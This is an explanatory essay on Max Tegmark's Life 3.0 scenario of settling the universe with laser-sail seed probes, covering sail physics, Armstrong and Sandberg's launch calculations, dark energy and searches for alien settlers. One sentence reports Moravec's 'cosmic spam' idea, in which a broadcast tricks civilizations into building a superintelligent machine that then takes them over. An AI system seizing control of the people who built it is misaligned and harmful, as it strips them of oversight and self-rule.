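# Cosmic settlement by laser sails and self-replicating probes in Max Tegmark's Life 3.0

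## What Tegmark describes and where the ideas come from

*Life 3.0* (2017) is a popular book about the future of artificial intelligence by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Much of it concerns the next decades and centuries, including jobs, weapons, law, and how a transition to machines smarter than people could go well or badly. Chapter 6, "Our Cosmic Endowment", looks billions of years further ahead. In its section "Gaining Resources Through Cosmic Settlement", Tegmark asks how much matter life could ever use under the laws of physics. His answer includes a scenario in which small robots ride laser beams to other stars, build a civilization where they land, and send out more robots.

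The question follows from the previous section, where Tegmark works out how much energy and computation a given amount of matter could yield. He concludes that matter is in a sense the only resource advanced life needs, since such life could turn it into anything else. Once a civilization uses its matter as well as physics permits, it can do more only by getting more matter from space. Tegmark expects ambitious civilizations to want this, because nearly any goal, from longevity to knowledge, requires resources. He counts only ordinary matter, which is made of atoms. Dark matter is about six times as plentiful but passes straight through planets, and he leaves open whether anyone could capture it.

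### Superintelligence, dark energy and the reachable universe

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at every intellectual task. The British mathematician Irving Good described something close to it in 1965 under the name "ultraintelligent machine". Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Tegmark's settlement scenario begins after that explosion, when technology is limited only by the laws of physics. The date hardly matters to the argument. Tegmark notes that if the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang took a week, the next 10,000 years would last less than half a second.

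Dark energy is the unexplained cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe. Almost all galaxies are moving away from the Milky Way, and the distant ones recede faster and faster over time. Tegmark compares reaching them to running for a train that is pulling out of a station. A runner who starts too far away never catches it, because the train ends up faster than any runner. He estimates that even a traveler at the speed of light could never reach galaxies that are now more than about 17 billion light-years away. Relativity allows galaxies to recede faster than light because its speed limit applies to motion through space, not to the expansion of space itself.

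The reachable universe is everything inside that distance, the region that something leaving now at up to the speed of light could eventually reach. The 17 billion light-years are a comoving distance, measured on a grid that stretches with the universe so that galaxies stay nearly fixed on it. Cosmologists usually scale the grid to match today's distances, so the figure is also how far away the farthest reachable galaxies are now.

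Tegmark counts at most 10 billion galaxies in this region, out of about 200 billion visible from Earth. These figures are rough and do not quite agree with his others, since 10 billion out of 200 billion leaves 95 percent out of reach, but he also writes that over 98 percent are. They also depend on dark energy keeping a constant strength. If it decayed, the expansion of the universe would slow down instead of speeding up, and settlers might keep reaching new galaxies for as long as they survived.

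A table of particle counts (protons and neutrons) shows how much matter this is. The right-hand column below is derived from those counts.

| Region | Particles, by Tegmark's estimate | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's biosphere | 10^43 | |
| Earth | 10^51 | 100 million times |
| Solar System | 10^57 | 1 million times |
| Galaxy | 10^69 | 1 trillion times |
| Everything reachable at half the speed of light | 10^75 | 1 million times |
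| Everything reachable at the speed of light | 10^76 | about 10 times |

These figures are upper limits, because they count all the matter within reach, not just what a civilization would manage to collect. The reachable universe contains about 10^33 times as much matter as the biosphere, and our Galaxy alone contains about 10^26 times as much. Travel between galaxies therefore raises the limit by a factor of ten million. A reader who accepts interstellar settlement but doubts intergalactic settlement can still expect an enormous expansion, though with only a tiny fraction of the total reachable matter.

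### The scenario, step by step

Earlier writers on cosmic settlement mostly tried to work out how to transport people. Even near the speed of light, a trip to another galaxy takes millions of years as measured on Earth. Tegmark says these writers considered freezing the astronauts, flying so close to light speed that the travelers age slowly, or sending a community that would live aboard for tens of thousands of generations. He proposes sending no people, only a machine that can make everything else on arrival.

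The journey starts with a laser sail, a thin mirror that a distant laser pushes along. Light exerts a small pressure on whatever reflects it, so a powerful enough beam can accelerate a low-mass craft to great speed without onboard fuel. Tegmark would run the laser on sunlight. At the largest scale, the power could come from a Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors orbiting a star to capture most of its light. He describes structures of this type earlier in the chapter. Braking is harder because the laser is behind the craft and can only push it onward. Tegmark uses physicist Robert Forward's solution, in which the outer ring of the sail detaches, moves ahead and reflects the beam back against the craft.

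The cargo is what Tegmark calls a seed probe, a robot that can land on an asteroid or planet and build up a civilization from local material. Because it needs no cabin, food or air, the sail and the laser can be far smaller than for a crewed ship. The probe's first large job is to build an antenna big enough to receive detailed blueprints, which the home civilization transmits at the speed of light. The probe therefore doesn't have to carry full instructions, but it must carry those for mining and refining material and assembling the antenna. It uses the blueprints to build industry, then lasers, then new seed probes, and the lasers launch the probes toward the next stars.

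Repeated often enough, this settles a galaxy one solar system at a time. For travel between galaxies, Tegmark suggests that probes could hop between stray stars, which were thrown out of their home galaxies and now drift through intergalactic space. He gives no figure for the distance between these stars. *Our Next Billion Years*, the excerpt from the book that appeared in *Discover* magazine, omits the stray stars. It therefore describes a method for spreading through only a single galaxy, but still includes the claim that intergalactic settlement looks "rather simple". In the book the phrase is "rather straightforward".

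Tegmark argues that once machines have settled a place, the home civilization can send people there as data. The modest version transmits a person's DNA, about two gigabytes, and the AI at the other end incubates a baby and raises it. In the more ambitious version, the AI assembles adults atom by atom, with memories scanned from the originals on Earth. Both versions require that people have first succeeded in giving the AI the goal of bringing humans there.

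Tegmark also mentions two alternatives to hopping. One, from *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015), uses "expanders", probes that never stop and reproduce in flight from matter they scoop up. The other, which Tegmark calls "cosmic spam", comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. A civilization broadcasts a message that tricks younger civilizations into building a superintelligent machine, which then takes them over. The civilization would spread this way at essentially the speed of light, but only to places where somebody is listening.

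### Two worked examples

Tegmark illustrates the pace of settlement with a star 10 light-years away. A probe takes 20 years to get there, averaging half the speed of light. Settling the system and building new lasers and probes takes another 10 years. Each cycle moves the frontier 10 light-years in 30 years, so the settled region grows as a sphere whose edge advances at a third of the speed of light. At that rate, crossing 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Galaxy, would take about 300,000 years.

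The stop for construction accounts for the whole drop from a half to a third. If each hop covers a distance d at speed v and is followed by a pause T, the frontier moves at an average speed of d / (d/v + T). The pause therefore matters less when hops are longer. With hops of 100 light-years, the same speed and the same 10 years of building, each cycle takes 210 years and the frontier moves at about 0.48 of the speed of light. The one-third figure is an illustration that depends on the spacing Tegmark picked and on the assumption that a robot can turn an untouched solar system into a laser-building economy within a decade.

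On the same hop, transmitting the blueprints separately lets the probe build from newer designs. A signal covers 10 light-years in 10 years, so if the home civilization launches the probe in year 0 and sends the blueprints in year 10, both arrive in year 20, and the designs are a decade newer than any the probe could have carried. The probe can't receive anything until the antenna is built, so in practice the senders would keep transmitting. A message sent as late as year 20 would still arrive in year 30, when the first new probes are due to leave.

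The gain equals the probe's travel time minus the signal's, or d/v − d/c, where c is the speed of light. It grows with distance, reaching a million years on an unbroken flight of a million light-years at half the speed of light. It becomes very small as the probe's speed approaches that of light. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the blueprints for the 10 light-year hop could be only about five weeks newer than the probe.

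Sending the plans separately would save little weight. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated in *Eternity in six hours* that a gram of diamond, with two types of carbon atom standing for 0 and 1, could hold 5 × 10^22 bits, about twenty times their figure for all the data in the human world. They put the software and blueprints for a self-copying probe at no more than a few grams. Transmission would let probes receive newer designs, but this advantage would be temporary if Tegmark is right that technology will soon reach the limits set by physics. After that, a home civilization would have no better blueprints to send, although it might still want to transmit people or new orders.

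### Where the ideas come from

The notes to chapter 6 contain two references that bear directly on the scenario. For the sail, Tegmark cites Forward's 1984 paper on round trips to the stars with laser-pushed sails, and he credits it with the answer to a question that had eluded him, how such a craft could stop. For civilizations that expand across the universe he cites Olson, an American physicist. (The main text dates that work to 2014, when a preprint came out; the journal version is from 2015.)

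Forward wrote about reaching nearby stars, and Olson modeled what happens on the largest scales once probes can cross between galaxies. Olson relies on Armstrong and Sandberg for the claim that they can. On his first page he cites their "more detailed technological analysis", which found intergalactic travel not much harder or more expensive than interstellar travel. Their paper is the closest technical treatment of what Tegmark describes. It gives figures for the probe's mass, speed and launch energy, whereas Tegmark's section gives no mass for the seed probe and no power for the laser.

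Tegmark does not cite *Eternity in six hours* in the notes to any chapter or mention it in the acknowledgments. As far as the references show, it influenced the book only through Olson.

Tegmark cites Sandberg in chapter 6, but for an online guide to Dyson spheres. In the section "When Civilizations Clash", he credits the philosopher Toby Ord and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research center where Armstrong and Sandberg worked, with an analysis of expanding civilizations similar to Olson's. Ord commented on parts of Tegmark's manuscript, and Armstrong and Sandberg also thank him. They took their treatment of cosmic expansion from "A Map of the Universe", a 2005 paper Tegmark co-wrote. These connections don't settle whether Tegmark knew Armstrong and Sandberg's paper. His probes hop from star to star, while Armstrong and Sandberg prefer to send probes straight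 to every target galaxy from one starting point, which they call high fan-out. This basic difference is perhaps a hint that he was not working from their paper.

Olson had also used the term "seed probe" before Tegmark, for the craft that an expander builds in flight and leaves behind to slow down and settle a region. The usual term in the older literature is "von Neumann probe", meaning a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could in principle construct a complete copy of itself. Robert Freitas produced a detailed design for such a spacecraft in 1980. According to Armstrong and Sandberg, it would have run on fusion power, had a self-copying part weighing 500 tons, and needed 500 years to reproduce.

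In the same year, the physicist Frank Tipler used such probes to argue that intelligent aliens do not exist. He reasoned that a single civilization could fill the Galaxy with them, yet none are here. His argument is one answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no alien civilizations although there seem to have been many places and much time for one to arise. Tegmark's seed probe is similar, but the robot need not build another robot itself as long as it starts an industry that can, using plans that may arrive after it lands.

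## The calculations behind the scenario

### Forward's three missions

A mirror that reflects a beam of light straight back gains twice the beam's momentum. The force on a perfect mirror is therefore F = 2P/c, where P is the beam's power and c is the speed of light. Landis (1999) puts this at 6.7 newtons per gigawatt in *Advanced Solar- and Laser-pushed Lightsail Concepts*, a study for a NASA institute. A gigawatt, the whole output of a large power plant, would push only about as hard as a 700-gram book presses on a table, but it would keep pushing for as long as the laser runs.

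Forward's 1984 paper applies this to three missions. The figures below for the two probes come from LunarSail's *Using Laser-Pushed Lightsails For Interstellar Travel*, a web summary of the paper. Those for the crewed ship come from Forward's later account in *Advanced Space Propulsion Study* (1987).

| Mission | Destination | Laser power (terawatts) | Sail width | Top speed (share of light speed) | Duration |
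|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that flies past | Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years | 0.065 | 3.6 km | 11% | 40 years |
| Probe that stops | Alpha Centauri | 7.2, then 26 to brake | 100 km | 21% | 41 years |
| Crewed round trip | Epsilon Eridani, 10.8 light-years | 43,000 | 1,000 km | 50% | 51 years |

Tegmark writes that Forward's design could take humans to Alpha Centauri in forty years. The destination and travel time match Forward's second mission, but Landis describes that craft as a probe. Only the third mission carries people, and its crew would reach Epsilon Eridani after 20 years, explore for five and fly home. This error doesn't affect Tegmark's scenario, which sends robots. The probe needs a 7.2-terawatt laser and the crewed ship a 43,000-terawatt one, which supports his point that leaving people out makes the laser far smaller, although the crewed ship also flies more than twice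 as fast. His own example of travelling 10 light-years in 20 years requires about the crewed ship's speed.

The second mission uses the ring brake that Tegmark describes. A 71-ton payload sail, 30 kilometers wide, sits in the middle of a ring that is 100 kilometers across and ten times as heavy. The laser accelerates both at 0.05 meters per second squared. They take about 40 years, almost the whole trip, to reach 21 percent of the speed of light. The two parts separate near the star, and the ring's curved surface reflects light from the laser, now at 26 terawatts, back onto the payload sail to slow it down. The same light pushes the ring on past the star. By F = 2P/c, the payload sail would stop within about a year. By then the ring is roughly a tenth of a light-year ahead and still has to focus the light on a target 30 kilometers wide, which is difficult for a thin metal film.

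The size of these sails depends on how much heat they can tolerate. Metal absorbs some of the laser light, and Parkin (2018), an engineer on the Breakthrough Starshot sail project, puts the limit for Forward's sails at less than 10 kilowatts per square meter. A more powerful laser therefore requires a larger sail, which adds mass. Landis studied nonmetallic films that absorb less light and tolerate more heat. In his preliminary analysis, they reduced the laser power needed for a flyby from 65 gigawatts to 0.45 gigawatts.

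### Why a laser at home cannot stop a distant probe

Every beam of light spreads. The width of the lens times the width of the spot it makes roughly equals the wavelength times the distance. Landis uses a stricter version that multiplies the right side by 2.44, so that the spot is the circle containing 84 percent of the light.

Forward planned a lens 1,000 kilometers wide, made of rings of thin plastic film and floating between Saturn and Uranus. For light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimeter, the stricter rule gives a spot about 100 kilometers wide at Alpha Centauri, the width of the ring sail. Forward says the beam would hold together for 44 light-years, the distance at which the spot becomes as wide as the lens and the crewed ship's sail. The optics of all three missions therefore work in theory, but the lens may be impractical. Gilster (2005), in *Fine-Tuning the Interstellar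 Lightsail*, reports a 2003 analysis that found this type of lens inefficient and probably hard to steer.

At a million light-years, the same lens makes a spot 23 million kilometers wide, and a 1,000-kilometer sail would catch about two billionths of the light. To catch most of it, the lens and sail would each have to be about 150,000 kilometers wide, or twelve times the width of Earth. If the sail were only one kilometer wide, the lens would have to be more than twice as wide as the orbit of Neptune. A shorter wavelength would make the spot smaller, but the sail must be able to reflect it. According to LunarSail, Marx ran into this problem in 1966. He limited the transmitter to one square kilometer, which required hard X-rays, and he gave up on the idea because no lightweight sail could reflect them.

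Launching a probe is easier than braking it because the probe gains its speed close to home. Forward's flyby probe, for example, reaches full speed within 0.17 light-years. Only braking needs a tight beam at the destination, so stopping probes in another galaxy requires either lasers along the way or brakes on board.

The first option is to put stations at Tegmark's stray stars. With lenses and sails of Forward's largest size, the stars could be at most 44 light-years apart. Making both the lenses and the sails ten times as wide would raise this limit to 4,400 light-years. Each station would need its own laser and lens, and would have to brake the next probe as well as launch it.

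### Brakes on board

Armstrong and Sandberg choose the second option. They use exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what later engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and that machines can take over any task that can be done. They admit that showing a device breaks no physical law is much easier than estimating when or how anyone could make it.

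Armstrong and Sandberg use the first assumption to estimate the mass of their replicator, the part of the probe that lands and copies itself. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram, yet it builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. By analogy, they allow 30 grams for a replicator with its AI and manipulator arms. This figure is a guess, because an acorn grows in soil with air and water, while their replicator has to refine its materials from an asteroid. They suggest legs like a centipede's, roots that extract minerals, and tools that plants lack, such as lasers. As an upper bound, they take the 500 tons of Freitas's 1980 design, about 17 million times as much.

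The replicator stops with a rocket, and the mass required grows exponentially. The launch mass divided by the final mass is e raised to the power artanh(v/c)/u, where v is the speed to lose and u is the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of light speed. "Eternity in Six Hours" estimates u at 0.084 for fusion. Stopping from 80 percent of light speed then takes a craft about 450,000 times as heavy as its payload. For a 30-gram payload that is 13.6 tons, which the paper rounds up to 15. If the exhaust were a tenth slower, the craft would need more than four times that mass. From 99 percent of light speed, a fusion craft would weigh over a billion tons and a fission craft more than Jupiter, so antimatter is the only remaining option.

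To get these masses, Armstrong and Sandberg assume that fuel makes up 95 percent of the rocket and that the rocket gradually feeds its own structure into the exhaust. The engine would have to keep running while the craft shrinks from tons to grams, and they describe no engine that could do this. On the other hand, they leave out lighter brakes, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field.

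### Six hours of sunlight

The energy comes from a Dyson swarm built out of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometer of solar panels on the planet's surface. The collectors turn a third of the sunlight they receive into usable energy, and a tenth of that energy lifts material into space. Half the material is suitable for new collectors, which take five years to make and put in place.

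The job goes fast because each collector lifts enough material to build many more. One square kilometer of collectors lifts about 33 kilograms a second, which in five years is enough for nearly 700 square kilometers of new ones. A full swarm at Mercury's distance covers 4 × 10^16 square kilometers, so growing to that size from one square kilometer takes about six rounds. Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation finishes dismantling the planet in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. Even if each round took fifty years, the work would take only a few centuries. The result therefore depends much less on the exact figures than on whether machines can run the whole cycle without help.

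The swarm then powers a direct launch. Apart from the risk of collision, a far galaxy takes no more energy to reach than a near one, because the probe coasts for longer. Stopping at stars along the way would waste time while the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three stages would be enough to settle every reachable star.

The best-known result is that the energy to launch the fusion probes can be collected in six hours. A 15-ton probe at 80 percent of light speed has 9 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.52 billion probes and 1.37 × 10^30 joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, of which the swarm captures a third, and the launchers lose half of that. The remaining 6.3 × 10^25 watts supply the total in 21,600 seconds. The table gives this collection time for each type of brake.

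| Brake | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass with 30 g replicator | Galaxies | Time with 30 g replicators | Time with 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
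| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The last row is for probes that let the expansion of the universe slow them down, which works only for the most distant galaxies.

Collecting the energy would take six hours. Launching the probes in that time would require 70,000 launches a second. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest using lasers or coilguns, which accelerate a craft with magnets along a barrel. To bring a probe to 80 percent of light speed at an acceleration of 10,000 times Earth's gravity, a coilgun would need a barrel about 600 million kilometers long, four times the distance from Earth to the Sun.

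The antimatter row understates the energy needed. It counts only the energy content of the fuel, but Forward estimated that producing antimatter takes about 10,000 times as much energy as the antimatter gives back. At that rate the two hours become more than two years, which is still very little for a civilization with a Dyson swarm.

### The dust problem

Dust could change the result far more. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain of just over a billionth of a gram hits with 800 kilojoules of energy. Armstrong and Sandberg compare this to a grenade and assume it is the most a probe can survive. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is e^(dAρ), where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies the exponent is about 3.4, so 31 probes are needed, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume 40 to be safe.

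With ten times as much dust, the exponent is 34 and the number of probes rises to nearly 10^15. The antimatter probes would require about five billion years of sunlight instead of two hours. The formula overestimates the dust density because it uses today's value, although the expansion of the universe thins the dust. Correcting for this cuts the exponent by more than half, but the number of probes still grows exponentially with the amount of dust.

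A wider probe has the same effect as more dust, which exposes a serious gap in the six-hour result. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a cross-section of one square centimeter, with the craft packed tightly while it coasts. A 15-ton craft that thin, with the density of water, would be 150 kilometers long. At 80 percent of light speed, their dust model gives this craft an exponent of about 0.3, so two probes per galaxy are plenty. With a cross-section of one square meter, the exponent is about 3,000, and no number of launches would be enough.

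A heavy craft could survive more than a grenade blast. It could also send a disposable shield ahead to ionize the grains and deflect them with a magnetic field. Armstrong and Sandberg mention this idea but leave it out of their calculation. The fusion probes need some protection of this sort, and the energy calculation should include its mass.

They also concede that dust inside the Galaxy may make it impossible to launch straight from the Sun. They propose using a few staging points several thousand light-years outside the Galaxy instead. This would add almost nothing to the travel time, but the staging points would need their own launchers and a power source comparable to the Sun.

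### How speed sets reach

In Olson's model, the expanders fly at a fixed speed relative to the galaxies around them. They need continual thrust to hold that speed, and Olson suggests an engine powered by a tiny black hole, with a magnetic scoop to gather fuel. At set intervals the expanders build more of themselves, so the front stays equally dense as it grows, and release the seed probes that settle each region. The expanders never wait for this work, so slow construction delays the use of a region but doesn't slow the front.

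Tegmark's rule that 1 percent more speed brings 3 percent more galaxies follows from the settlement front's fixed speed. If a is the size of the universe relative to today, then in a short time dt light covers a comoving distance of c dt/a, and a front with speed v covers v dt/a. The front therefore always travels v/c times as far as light, and this ratio also holds for the farthest distance each can ever reach. The volume the front can fill is (v/c)^3 times the volume light can reach. Since 1.01 cubed is about 1.03, 1 percent more speed gives about 3 percent more volume, and so about 3 percent more galaxies.

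The rule requires galaxies to be spread evenly. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, says this holds beyond roughly 300 million light-years, a distance that only fronts faster than about 2 percent of light speed can reach.

The speed in the rule is the front's average speed, including stops. At half the speed of light, a front reaches an eighth of the galaxies that light could. At one-third of light speed, as in Tegmark's example, it reaches one twenty-seventh. Because stops slow the front, the distance between stray stars affects how much of the universe probes can settle if they hop from one such star to the next.

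In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations, the number of reachable galaxies falls much faster with decreasing launch speed than the cube rule predicts, because their probes coast. They find 4.13 billion galaxies within reach at 99 percent of light speed and 116 million at 50 percent, a ratio of 36 where the rule gives 8. As space expands, a coasting probe loses momentum relative to the galaxies it passes, and it has lost half by the time the universe doubles in size. A probe launched at 50 percent of light speed has then slowed to 28 percent, while one launched at 99 percent is still moving at 96 percent, because so close to light speed a large change in momentum barely alters the speed.

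The table compares coasting probes with a front that keeps its speed by thrusting or relaunching. The figures for the front follow from the cube rule and the cosmological values that Armstrong and Sandberg use.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Reach, coasting (billion light-years) | Reach, speed maintained (billion light-years) | Galaxies, coasting | Galaxies, speed maintained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
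| 50% | 4.0 | 7.7 | 116 million | 0.8 billion |
| 80% | 7.6 | 12.4 | 762 million | 3.3 billion |
| 99% | 13.3 | 15.3 | 4.13 billion | 6.3 billion |

At half the speed of light, probes that coast all the way reach only a little over half the distance, and one-seventh of the galaxies, that they could reach by stopping to relaunch. Ord likewise puts the loss of distance at up to 50 percent. Direct launch therefore suits very fast probes, while slower ones gain a lot from relaunching. Ord expects the stops to take little time compared with the flights, since galaxies are typically millions of light-years apart.

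The limit on how far settlement can reach is fairly secure as long as dark energy stays constant. Ord calculates that light leaving now can reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light-years away. Tegmark gives 17 billion, and Armstrong and Sandberg's values imply about 15.5 billion. Estimates of the number of reachable galaxies differ more. Ord's is about 20 billion and Tegmark's is at most 10 billion, mainly because Ord assumes twice as many galaxies in the observable universe. Tegmark also gives two conflicting figures for the share of observable galaxies that are out of reach, 95 percent and 98 percent. Ord calculates that just under 5 percent are within reach, so 95 percent is about right and 98 percent is too high.

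Ord also calculates the losses from delay. About three galaxies become unreachable every year, or one part in 5 billion of the total. A delay of 100 million years loses about 2 percent, and a billion years about 20 percent. By the cube rule, a civilization could spend about 150 million years making its probes 1 percent faster and still reach as many galaxies. Waiting the 11,400 years needed to power 500-ton replicators would lose about two millionths of the reachable galaxies.

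## What experiments and observations show

The calculations depend on four assumptions. A sail must survive the laser beam that propels it, a machine must be able to copy itself, dark energy must stay constant, and no other civilization can have already claimed the galaxies. Experiments and surveys now provide evidence on all four, but much more on some than on others.

### Sail membranes in the laboratory

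Much of the recent work on light sails uses silicon nitride, a ceramic that absorbs almost no near-infrared light and is strong enough to stretch into a very thin film. In *Direct Radiation Pressure Measurements for Lightsail Membranes* (2024, published in *Nature Photonics* in 2025), Michaeli, Gao and colleagues measured how hard a laser pushes such a film. Their test sail was 50 nanometers thick and 40 micrometers wide, narrower than a hair, and hung from tiny springs in a vacuum. It reflected about 40 percent of the light. The beam pushed it with 80 femtonewtons (8 × 10^-14 newtons) of force and moved it less than the width of an atom.

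A group at Delft University of Technology has since pushed a larger sail with much more force. *High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails* (Norder, Keşkekler and Norte, 2026) describes a film 200 nanometers thick with a pattern of tiny holes designed to make it reflect 99 percent of the laser light. The reflecting pad was 2 millimeters wide and hung from thin tethers above a silicon base. A 210-watt beam moved it 1.75 micrometers in 50 millionths of a second, about 10,000 times as far as earlier tests had moved a single-layer sail. The formula F = 2P/c gives a force of about 1.4 micronewtons.

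The beam also bent the sail. The sail's center warmed more than its edges, and simulations suggest that a difference of only about 8 °C is enough to make the film buckle. Within milliseconds, heat was distorting the sail more than light was pushing it. Norder and colleagues ran the test in air, which cools the film, and at about 3 percent of the intensity planned for an interstellar launch. They expect buckling to be substantially worse in a vacuum. The film held up well. One device eventually failed after tests at up to 280 watts, but the crack started in its silicon base.

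They also estimate that a sail of this kind, 45 centimeters wide and carrying one gram, would reach 90 kilometers per second after five minutes under a 48-megawatt laser. That would be very fast for a trip to Mars, but Tegmark's example of half the speed of light is about 1,700 times faster.

Other recent work deals with unfolding and steering. Students at Cornell University published results from two light-sail experiments, Alpha CubeSat and Sailing to the Stars (Williams, 2026, *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions*). Researchers at Texas A&M University used a laser to move devices smaller than the width of a hair in all three dimensions (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Say They've Figured Out a Way to Get to Alpha Centauri*).

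### Breakthrough Starshot and the distance still to go

In 2016 the investor Yuri Milner pledged $100 million toward Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send tiny probes past Alpha Centauri at 20 percent of the speed of light. A 100-gigawatt laser array on Earth would push each probe for about ten minutes by shining on a one-gram sail four meters wide. A Delft sail design in *Pentagonal Photonic Crystal Mirrors* (2024) would weigh about three grams at a similar size, and the researchers found that a one-gram version would be impossible to manufacture.

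Starshot's director told Scientific American that the project is now on hold (*How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*). James Benford, who led the sail team, objects to reports that it failed. In *Starshot Is a Success* (2026), he says that the project paused in 2024 to restructure and that its first phase did its job of looking for problems that would rule the idea out. He also says that the solutions exist only as concepts and still need experiments. The final report remains unpublished. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose roadmap inspired the project, puts its spending at about $4.5 million, while Benford puts it at $25 million.

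The laser is also far from ready. Researchers have combined tens of lasers into one beam in the laboratory, but Starshot needs a 100-gigawatt array. Scientific American gives a current price of about $100 per watt, at which the array would cost $10 trillion. Starshot needs the price to fall to one to five cents per watt, or $1 billion to $5 billion in total.

Starshot's probes would not stop. According to *Sending Life to the Stars* (Fernandez, 2022), any that came too close to a planet would burn up in its atmosphere or be destroyed when they hit the surface. Forward's stopping probe would need 72 times the power of Starshot's laser to launch and 260 times to brake, and its payload sail would be 15 million times as wide as the one tested in Delft. Armstrong and Sandberg's probe carries its own brake, but at 15 tons it has millions of times the mass of a Starshot probe. The laboratory tests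 support the basic physics of pushing a sail but provide almost no evidence about landing a factory.

### Machines that copy themselves

Nobody has built a machine that makes a copy of itself from raw material. The closest demonstrations start with finished parts. In 2005, researchers at Cornell showed a small tower of robotic cubes that could build a second tower from cubes the researchers supplied. In 2008, a 3D printer from the RepRap project made the plastic parts for another printer, but people had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the copy.

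Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, works on making the parts from lunar rock. His group has 3D-printed components of an electric motor, and he proposes using vacuum tubes instead of computer chips. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, calls self-replication a near-term capability. That seems optimistic, since no one has yet joined mining, refining, manufacturing and assembly into a loop that runs without help.

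Chips are probably the hardest part, because making them takes extremely pure materials and machines that are among the most complex products of the world economy. Vacuum tubes avoid this problem but are far too bulky to run an advanced AI. A seed probe could bring its first chips from home, but it would have to make more for the probes it launches. Refining is difficult because rock contains many elements mixed together, and the chemicals that separate them must be recycled or made on site. Motors need magnetic cores, insulated coils and precise bearings, so even a simple robot arm depends on several industries.

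Life shows that self-copying is possible, and the 30-gram replicator relies on that analogy. Engineers who start from existing technology design much larger replicators. In *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, Barlow (2012) describes robots that gather material, a slow assembler that refines it and makes parts, and a full factory that then builds the next probes. Barlow allows 1,000 years from landing to launch, while Tegmark allows ten. The longer pause would slow expansion from a third of light speed to about 1 percent, assuming Tegmark's hops of 10 light-years at half the speed of light, but it would hardly slow travel between galaxies.

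AI systems now produce mathematical proofs and algorithms that had eluded human experts, which supports Tegmark's premise that machines could invent better technology than people can. These results don't show that machines could also manufacture it, and Ellery doubts that language models are suited to manufacturing because they lack direct contact with the physical world.

### Whether dark energy is weakening

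Tegmark's limit on settlement assumes that dark energy stays constant, and he names its decay as a loophole. There is now some evidence that dark energy is changing. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. In March 2025 the DESI team published results from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow and of exploding stars, the data favored changing dark energy over constant dark energy at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which catalog of exploding stars was used.

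If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 2.8-sigma result about once in 200 tries and a 4.2-sigma result about once in 37,000. Physicists usually want 5 sigma, a chance of less than one in a million, before they claim a discovery. The strongest DESI result used exploding stars from the Dark Energy Survey. When that survey's team recalibrated its data in November 2025, the figure fell from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma. The evidence is therefore suggestive, but it depends heavily on that calibration.

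It also concerns the past, whereas the reachable universe depends on the future. If dark energy is constant, light leaving now can reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light-years away, by Ord's figure. If the density of dark energy instead fell by 40 percent each time the universe doubled in size, the limit would be about 27 billion light-years, and light could reach about four times as many galaxies. That rate of decline is roughly today's rate in the DESI fit with the strongest signal.

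If dark energy's density fell by more than three-quarters each time cosmic distances doubled, the acceleration of the universe's expansion would eventually end. There would then be no limit to how far settlers could travel, and delay would matter much less. But a weakening dark energy could instead turn negative and make the universe collapse, which would limit the time available to settlers.

### Why the sky looks empty

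If probes can cross between galaxies, visitors to Earth could have come from outside the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg ran their calculation backward to count the galaxies from which probes could have arrived by now. They found 2.6 million galaxies for probes that set out 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million for probes that set out 5 billion years ago at 99 percent of light speed. Such early starts are plausible because an estimated three-quarters of the Milky Way's stars that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun. The counts depend on the same assumptions about dust and braking as the forward calculation.

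A civilization that used most of a galaxy's starlight would have to give off that energy as infrared heat, and astronomers have searched for that heat. The largest such search, which Griffith and colleagues published in 2015, covered about 100,000 galaxies and found none where a civilization could be turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into heat. Ellery reports that searches have found no galaxy-wide signature, and no Dyson spheres in data from two infrared satellites. Dust also gives off infrared light, so a civilization that used a smaller share of the starlight would be much harder to identify.

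Distant galaxies are a poor place to look for very fast settlers. Ignoring the expansion of space, a front that started a billion light-years away at 99 percent of the speed of light would arrive only 10 million years after the first light from its origin. The Solar System still seems untouched, which is better evidence against such settlers. This rules out anyone who takes all the matter they can find, but perhaps not a small probe that stopped for supplies. Ellery thinks traces of mining on asteroids would be hard to tell from natural processes, and suggests searching the Moon for the isotopes that an old nuclear reactor would leave.

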